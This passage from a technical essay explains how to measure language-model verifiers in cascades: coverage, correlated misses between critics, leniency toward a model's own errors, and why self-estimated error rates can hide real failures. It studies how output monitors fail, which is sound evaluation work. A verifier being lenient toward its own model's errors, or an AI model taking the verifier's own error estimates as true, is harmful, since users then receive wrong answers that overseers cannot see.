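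Some of this loss came from steps that were correct but made no progress. A step that only restates the problem, for example, can score highly because it contains no error. When Fadeeva and colleagues replaced the step scores with predictions of whether a partial solution would reach the right answer, the average rose to 58.7%.

They got better results by following the scores less strictly. Their method proposes one step at a time and accepts it with a probability that rises with its score. After five rejections, it picks one of the rejected steps at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. With the same step scores that gave beam search 46.0%, this method averaged 61.8%, and adding the predictions of success raised it to 63.1%. Voting explains part of the difference, since beam search with a vote scored 57.0%.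 A wrong step with a high score can still enter one solution but is less likely to appear in all five.

### Escalating to a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model answers every question, and a verifier selects which answers to replace with those of a stronger model. The cascade saves more money when fewer questions go to the stronger model, but the quality of its answers depends on how many of the cheap model's errors the verifier catches.

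In the AltSlate study by Rajput and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's α rose from 0.12 to 0.55 as the cheap model grew, but levelled off at 7 billion parameters. A developer who upgrades the cheap model should measure α again, because the old figure may be far too low.

A stronger verifier can solve this problem, but it costs more. On harder problems, GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. Nearly half of those questions therefore went to the expensive model.

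Rajput and colleagues blame this cost on excessive rejection, but their figures suggest that the main cause was the number of mistakes the cheap model made. If the verifier caught 95% of the errors, wrong answers made up 37 of the 46 percentage points and correct ones 9, so about four in five escalations were justified. The strong verifier also had to read every answer before deciding which ones to replace.

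### An error rate measured through the verifier

Operators of a cascade usually have no answer key, so they may use the verifier to estimate how many errors reach users. This estimate leaves out the errors that reach users because the verifier accepted them. Suppose a cheap model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The verifier catches 100 of these errors, and the stronger model corrects them all. The other 100 reach users, so the true error rate is 10%. When the operator uses the verifier to check the delivered answers, it accepts those 100 again, and the estimated error rate is 0%.

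Rajput and colleagues compared estimated and true error rates in a cascade that repeatedly retrained its cheap model. Qwen2.5-7B answered grade-school problems, GPT-4o-mini checked the answers, and an OpenAI model replaced the rejected ones. The estimated error rate stayed at about 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%, so the estimate did not show that the cheap model was getting worse.

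This was a single training run, and a run with a different random seed could go differently. But the estimate was far too low even when the true rate was at its lowest, and Rajput and colleagues argue that differences between seeds could not plausibly explain such a large gap.

The rejection rate can be misleading too. If the cheap model's errors become more convincing, the verifier rejects fewer answers, so costs fall and the model seems to have improved even though more errors reach users.

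### Training on rejected answers

Rajput and colleagues tried to improve small models by retraining them after each round on a stronger model's answers to the questions the verifier judged they had failed. They tested two small models with three sources of corrections, and the retraining made the small models worse every time. With repeated training, the error rate eventually reached 100% as the model stopped following the required answer format.

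The verifier's missed errors probably didn't cause this collapse. The training examples all came from questions the model found difficult, and another model had written the answers in a different style. Rajput and colleagues suggest that this mix destabilised the small models.

Even if a training loop worked, errors that the verifier missed would limit it. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong and the verifier accepts half of those wrong answers, 10% of all answers are wrong and never lead to a correction. Training on other questions may fix some of these errors, but the loop doesn't target them.

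Rajput and colleagues could show this limit only in a simulation with a simple classifier. The share of wrong answers that reached users fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while the verifier's estimate of that share stayed below 5%. When the classifier also trained on its accepted answers, the share stopped falling at 30%, because the classifier learned from accepted errors as if they were correct. These percentages depend on how the simulation defined the verifier's blind spot, so they don't predict the limit for a language model.

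Verdicts can be useful in training when the labels come from outside the verifier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained small Qwen models only to judge their own answers to mathematics problems. A program labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a key. The models also became better at solving problems, and did about as well as models trained directly to solve them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 38.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 38.9% after training on solving, and wrote about a quarter as much text.

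Training on solving raised the smallest model's accuracy in judging another model's solutions by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 16.7 for training on judging. For the largest model, the two gains were nearly equal, at 4.4 and 5.0 points. Chen and colleagues used more reliable labels than Rajput and colleagues, but they also used a different training method, so the contrast between the two studies doesn't show how much the labels alone contributed.

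### When a local verdict is worth acting on

Whether rewinding helps depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many correct ones it spoils:

net gain = (share wrong × coverage × repair rate) − (share correct × false alarm rate × damage rate)

The repair rate should count only answers that would have stayed wrong without the intervention. The damage rate is the share of falsely flagged answers that go from correct to wrong.

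Suppose 40% of answers are wrong, the verifier catches half of them, and the model repairs 30% of those it catches. The repairs raise accuracy by 6 percentage points. If the verifier also interrupts 20% of the correct answers and the model then gets a tenth of those wrong, accuracy falls by 1.2 points, for a net gain of 4.8. If the verifier catches only 10% of the wrong answers, the gain and the loss cancel out. The same verifier can therefore be worth running on algebra, where many errors appear as false equations, and useless on word problems, where most errors might be misreadings.

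Rewinding also has to take little computation compared with starting again. An average answer by Qwen3-30B was about 3,300 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the algebra checker deleted only about two tokens per answer. Most of the extra computation came from the model redoing the step. Rewinding saves less if a critic requires a full model call for every step, or if a verifier detects an error only many steps later.

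Finally, the model has to be able to fix the error. A note that two numbers differ helps a model that can do the algebra but made a mistake. It helps much less on a problem the model never solves, because the note does not supply the missing method.

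## How to measure coverage and error correlation on a given task

Coverage depends on the solver's errors, so developers have to measure it with their own solver, verifier and problems. The most reliable method requires problems with known answers.

### The procedure

1. Run the solver on problems with an answer key, using the same settings as the real system. Hide the key from the verifier.
2. Use the key to mark each answer right or wrong. Label each error by its type and by whether the check can reach it.
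3. Fix the verifier's model, prompt and settings, and record its verdict on every answer, including the correct ones.
4. Run the same verifier again on the same answers.
5. Run a second verifier on the same answers.
6. Group the results by type of error and by difficulty of the problem.
7. Report the counts, with an interval for every rate.

The precision of an estimate of α depends on the number of wrong answers, not the number of problems. Rajput and colleagues used 300 problems for each of their grade-school solvers, but the stronger solvers got fewer than 100 of them wrong. As a result, their estimate of 55% for one solver had a 95% interval from 44% to 66%. A solver that is right 90% of the time has to answer about 4,000 problems to produce 400 errors.

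The grading needs checking too. Chen found that an early version of his grading program misread long answers, which changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. Jin and colleagues had an expert regrade 100 answers without seeing the automatic labels, and the expert's grades matched the labels on 98.

An answer key is enough to test a verifier that judges answers, but testing one that judges steps requires step labels, which can take a long time to produce. The experts who labelled Pandit and colleagues' *Hard2Verify* spent more than two and a half hours per solution on average. Labels for school arithmetic should take far less time.

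Whoever labels the errors should not see the verifier's verdicts, because an error may look more subtle once they know the verifier missed it. Labelling the type of each error separately from whether the verifier could check it helps the developer decide what to fix. For example, if an equation checker misses calculation slips because they are written in words, a program that extracts equations from prose might help.

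Some verdicts will be missing because the verifier's output is cut off or unreadable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) left out 30 of 210 responses because the judge's output did not yield ten clean verdicts, which left two of the 15 questions with no responses. If verdicts tend to go missing on difficult items, dropping those items makes a verifier look better than it is. It is safer to score each missing verdict as the action the real system would take, such as rejecting the answer. For one comparison, Jin and colleagues assumed that every missing output would have counted against their conclusion, and the conclusion still held.

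### A worked example

The data in this example are invented. A solver answers 1,000 problems and gets 400 wrong. Two language-model critics, A and B, judge every answer.

| Type of error | Wrong answers | A catches | A accepts | B accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | 160 | 144 (90%) | 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Wrong premise | 120 | 30 (25%) | 90 | 74 | 65 |
| Omission | 80 | 16 (20%) | 64 | 54 | 48 |
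| Unsupported claim | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| All | 400 | 210 (52.5%) | 190 | 160 | 130 |

A catches 210 of the 400 errors, so its coverage is 52.5%, with a 95% interval from about 47.5% to 57.5%. The rates for individual error types are less certain. A catches half of the 40 unsupported claims, but the interval for that rate runs from 34% to 66%.

A also accepts 570 of the 600 correct answers. Of the 760 answers it accepts, 190 are wrong, so users would see an error rate of 25%. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that links this rate to coverage. They derive it for a system that sends a fixed share of answers to review, but it only involves counting, so it applies here too:

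error rate among accepted answers = overall error rate × (1 − coverage) / (1 − share rejected)

A rejects 240 of the 1,000 answers and accepts the other 76%, so the error rate among accepted answers is 0.4 × 0.475 / 0.76 = 25%. If the overall error rate and the acceptance rate stay the same, higher coverage always lowers the error rate among accepted answers, so the two improvements are not separate evidence for a verifier.

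The breakdown by type also helps predict what will happen when the solver changes. Suppose a new version makes 40 calculation slips instead of 160, and the same number of every other type of error. The solver now makes 280 errors instead of 400, and A catches 102 of them, so its coverage falls to 36%. Coverage falls because the solver makes fewer of the errors that A is good at catching, even though A still catches each type at the same rate.

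The same approach works for difficulty, which developers can measure by several models' success rates, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the real system receives a larger share of hard problems than the test set contains, developers can weight the results from each difficulty group to match that system's mix.

### Why planted errors give a different answer

It is much quicker to plant errors in correct solutions than to collect and label natural ones. But suppose the planted set in this example contains 85% calculation slips and 5% of each other type. With the same catch rates, A would catch

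0.85 × 90% + 0.05 × (25% + 20% + 50%) = 81%

of the planted errors, compared with 52.5% of the solver's own. Weighting the planted results by the natural mix of types would bring the figure back to 52.5%, but only because the example assumes that A catches planted and natural errors of the same type equally often.

Planted errors can also be easier to catch than naturally occurring errors of the same type, because the surrounding text may still contradict them. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested model reviewers on scientific manuscripts in which some edits changed a number in the abstract but not in the results.

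Software engineers had to estimate the coverage of their checks long before language models. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes a method by Mills that plants faults in a program before testing. If testers find 40 of 50 planted faults and 80 real ones, the method estimates that there were 100 real faults, because the testers found 80% of the planted ones. Musa and colleagues objected that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones.

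The same mistake would make the developer in the worked example greatly underestimate the number of errors. A catches 210 real errors. If the developer assumed from the planted test that this is 81% of them, they would estimate a total of about 258, but there are 400.

Planted errors are useful for testing whether a verifier can detect a rare type of error at all, because natural data may contain too few cases to tell. But a developer shouldn't report the catch rate on planted errors as coverage.

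### Counting the errors that both verifiers accept

A accepts 190 of the 400 wrong answers and B accepts 160. If their verdicts on wrong answers were independent, both would accept 190 × 160 / 400 = 76. Both actually accept 130, a co-failure rate of 32.5%.

The verdict correlation ρ compares the observed and expected rates, and divides the difference by the largest spread the two sets of verdicts allow:

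ρ = (0.325 − 0.475 × 0.4) / √(0.475 × 0.525 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.55

Part of this correlation arises because both critics find the same types of error difficult. If their verdicts were independent within each type, both would accept about 108 wrong answers, compared with the expected 76. Differences between types therefore explain about 32 of the 54 extra shared misses. The other 22 could come from shared misconceptions, or from some errors of each type being harder to spot than others. These data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

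The co-failure rate needs a confidence interval because it rests on a limited number of errors. Chen uses the exact (Clopper-Pearson) method, which gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 37% for 130 shared misses out of 400. The lower limit is the true rate at which 130 or more shared misses would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 130 or fewer would occur that rarely. The rate expected under independence, 19%, is well below this interval.

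This method also works for very small counts. For Chen's 5 shared failures on 63 programming problems, the interval runs from 2.6% to 17.6%. For his 130 multiple-choice science questions, which had no shared failures, it still extends to almost 3%, so finding none in a small test is weak evidence that shared failures are rare.

These intervals assume that the items are independent. If the solver answers each problem five times, its answers to the same problem may share a mistake, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The developer should use one answer per problem or a method that groups answers to the same problem. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* grouped its results by planted error for this reason, using 145 errors.

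The shared misses reduce the benefit of adding B. Suppose both critics accept 540 of the 600 correct answers. If the system requires both to accept, it returns 540 correct answers and 130 wrong ones, so 80.6% of accepted answers are correct. If the critics missed errors independently, adding B would raise this share from 75.0% with A alone to 87.7% (540/616). The actual improvement is less than half of that, and the system rejects 30 correct answers that A alone would accept.

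It is best to publish the counts as well as the correlation, because a correlation can mean different things in different statistical models. Chen's model of shared failures uses the correlation between hidden scores, which was 0.78 for his solvers. The ordinary correlation between their right-or-wrong results was 0.53. An earlier version of his analysis used 0.53 by mistake, which made the observed rate of shared failure look 32 times higher than the model predicted, instead of about 2.5 times. With three or more verifiers, the developer has to count the errors that all of them accept, because correlations between pairs don't determine that number.

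### Estimating the correlation between repeated verdicts

Before paying for a second verifier, a developer can test what a second run of the first one would add. Suppose A judges the 400 wrong answers twice and accepts 190 each time, including 160 that it accepts both times. The average α is 0.475 and the share accepted twice is 0.40. Han estimates the correlation between repeated verdicts from these two numbers:

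ρ = (0.40 − 0.475²) / (0.475 × 0.525) = 0.70

A's second run catches 30 of the errors that A first accepted, while B catches 60. B does better partly because it is a better critic, since it catches 240 errors on its own and A catches 210.

More than two verdicts per answer give a better estimate. If A accepts a wrong answer in four of five runs, it accepts in both runs of six of the ten possible pairs, so that answer contributes 0.6. The average of these shares over all wrong answers estimates the chance that an error passes two checks. Groups of three runs give the chance of passing three checks, and so on up to the number of runs. In Han's simulation with 4,000 errors and a true ρ of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave an almost exact estimate.

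The errors must be ones the solver itself made, and the repeated runs must use the same amount of randomness as the real system. A verifier that always gives its most likely output will normally repeat its verdicts exactly, so running it again adds no information.

Predicting the effect of many checks is harder because it depends on the errors with acceptance rates close to 1. An error that passes each check 97% of the time still passes five in a row 86% of the time, so in Han's simulation, five verdicts per error could not separate such errors from those that always pass. With *R* verdicts per error, acceptance rates within about 1/*R* of 1 are hard to tell apart.

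With a budget of 2,000 verdicts, a developer could either judge 1,000 errors twice each, which gives a good estimate of ρ, or judge 40 errors 50 times each, which gives more information about the errors that always pass. But a sample of 40 errors may include very few that always pass.

Han suggests two ways to extend the estimates to more runs than were made. One fits a beta distribution to the acceptance rates. The other lets the distribution take any shape, so it can reveal a separate group of errors that always pass. In Han's simulation, this second method was the one that distinguished the two kinds of error, once there were 50 verdicts per error. A developer can test either method by fitting it to a few verdicts per error and comparing its predictions with verdicts left out of the fit.

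### Separating own-error dependence from leniency

Testing whether a verifier is more likely to accept its own model's mistakes than other models' mistakes requires several models to act as both solvers and verifiers, with every verifier checking every wrong answer. A high correlation between a verifier's repeated verdicts doesn't show this bias.

Here is an invented example with two models, M and N:

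| Verifier | Accepts M's errors | Accepts N's errors |
|---|---|---|
| M | 80% (odds 4) | 50% (odds 1) |
| N | 60% (odds 1.5) | 60% (odds 1.5) |

M seems strongly biased towards accepting its own errors, while N seems unbiased. But M's errors may be harder to detect than N's, which would raise both acceptance rates in the first column. We can separate these effects by assuming that bias multiplies the odds of a model accepting its own errors by the same factor for both models. Multiplying the odds for each model's own errors and dividing by the odds for the other model's errors gives (4 × 1.5) / (1 × 1.5) = 4. This ratio includes the factor twice, so the factor is √4 = 2. Apart from this bias, the odds of acceptance are also twice as high for M's errors as for N's. For N, the two effects cancel out, which hides its bias.

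With at least three models, the developer can estimate a separate factor for each one, as Jin and colleagues did for their six verifiers. They used a mixed-effects regression, which estimates some effects individually, such as each verifier's leniency, and treats others as random variation around an average.

Their regression includes three kinds of random variation. Some questions lead to errors that every verifier tends to accept. Some answers are more convincing than other answers to the same question. A verifier may also do especially badly on one question, whichever wrong answer it is given. Without these terms, related verdicts would count as independent evidence, which could make the results look more certain than they are.

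The regression uses only wrong answers, so it cannot show whether a verifier favours its own model's work in general. To test for that, the developer also needs Jin and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers, which took another 7,200 verdicts. Without this comparison, the developer can say that a verifier is unusually lenient towards its own model's errors, but not that it has special difficulty recognising them. Neither test identifies the cause, which could be a shared misconception, a familiar style or something else.

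### Why overlap between verifiers can't replace an answer key

Developers without an answer key can try to estimate the number of errors from how often two verifiers find the same ones. Biologists count animals in a similar way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark, and release some animals, then later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, they infer that they marked about half of the population. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 for fish entering a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who used it independently in 1930 for waterfowl.

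The method reached software inspections in 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Inspectors search a document separately, and a fault that two of them find counts as a recaptured animal. The simplest estimate is

total = (found by first inspector × found by second inspector) / found by both

In the worked example, A catches 210 errors and B catches 240, including 180 that both catch. The method therefore estimates a total of 210 × 240 / 180 = 280 errors. Together, A and B catch 270 different errors, so the estimate implies that 10 remain, when 130 actually do.

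The formula assumes B catches the same share of the errors A missed as of those A caught. B caught 180 of A's 210 errors, or 86%, but only 60 of the 190 that A missed, or 32%. The formula uses only errors that at least one critic caught, so the estimate would be 280 whether the number missed by both was 10 or 1,000.

Even this estimate depends on someone having confirmed which rejected answers were wrong, because the critics also reject some correct ones. Without an answer key, someone has to check the rejected answers to tell these false alarms from real errors.

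In software inspection, more inspectors and better formulas improve estimates of the number of defects, but only up to a point. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that NASA professionals had inspected, and compared the estimates with the known number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. For four or more, they recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Ahrefors and colleagues report that most later evaluations recommended the same version.

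Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method's assumptions do not fully hold for software, so it underestimates the remaining faults. They proposed a correction based on past experience. Such a correction still needs ground truth from earlier cases where the true number of faults became known.

When verifiers tend to miss the same errors, the method's estimate is usually too low. A high estimate therefore still suggests that many errors remain, but a low one doesn't show that few do.

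### Tasks without an answer key

Many tasks, such as judging a legal argument or reviewing a program's design, have no answer key. Developers can instead use expert audits, similar tasks with known answers, or later outcomes, but each leaves something unknown.

In an audit, experts judge a random sample of answers. The sample must include answers that the verifier accepted, since those contain the errors it missed. The cascade study by Rajput and colleagues showed how misleading an error rate can be when the same verifier computes it.

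To estimate coverage, the experts also need a sample of rejected answers. Suppose they judge 80 of the 760 answers that A accepted and 80 of the 240 that it rejected. They find 20 errors among the accepted answers (25%) and 70 among the rejected ones (87.5%). Applying these rates to all 1,000 answers gives 190 missed errors and 210 caught ones, so estimated coverage is 52.5%, the same as in the full data. The experts have judged only 160 answers instead of 1,000, but the estimate is much less precise. The 95% interval for the error rate among accepted answers runs from about 16% to 36%, so A may have missed anywhere from about 120 to 270 errors.

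The experts should not know the verifier's verdicts, which could influence their judgments. They can still miss errors, especially omissions, which most readers overlooked in the study by Park and colleagues. An audit therefore doesn't reveal how many errors both the experts and the verifier accept.

Auditors who want to find errors as well as count them can also check the answers that look most suspicious. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier to predict errors from a judging model's internal activity. When reviewers could check only 5% of answers, ranking answers with the classifier caught 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than ranking by the model's own probability of "yes". The classifier needed labelled answers from the same task. The error rate among answers chosen this way does not represent the rest, so the audit still needs a random sample.

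Random audits are more useful for measuring a system than for repairing it. In a simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of items and training on the errors found lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%, because most of the audited answers were outside the verifier's blind spot.

Another option is to measure the verifier on a similar task with an answer key. Rajput and colleagues used mathematics problems as a stand-in for tasks where correctness is harder to establish. However, the verifier may miss a different share of errors on the real task. Gulati and Wunder found that accuracy dropped even between two sets of mathematics problems. For all three models they tested, a classifier trained on one set ranked errors in the other less accurately than a classifier trained on that other set. They also changed some of the models' settings between the sets, so the difference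 in problems may not explain the whole drop.

Later events sometimes show which answers were wrong. For some of the NASA documents that Briand and colleagues used, the list of known defects came from problems developers discovered later in the project. Such a list would omit defects that never caused a noticeable problem. A wrong answer may also lead to a good result by luck, and if the system discards rejected answers, nobody learns whether they would have worked. By the time the outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced the solver, and the new one may make different errors.
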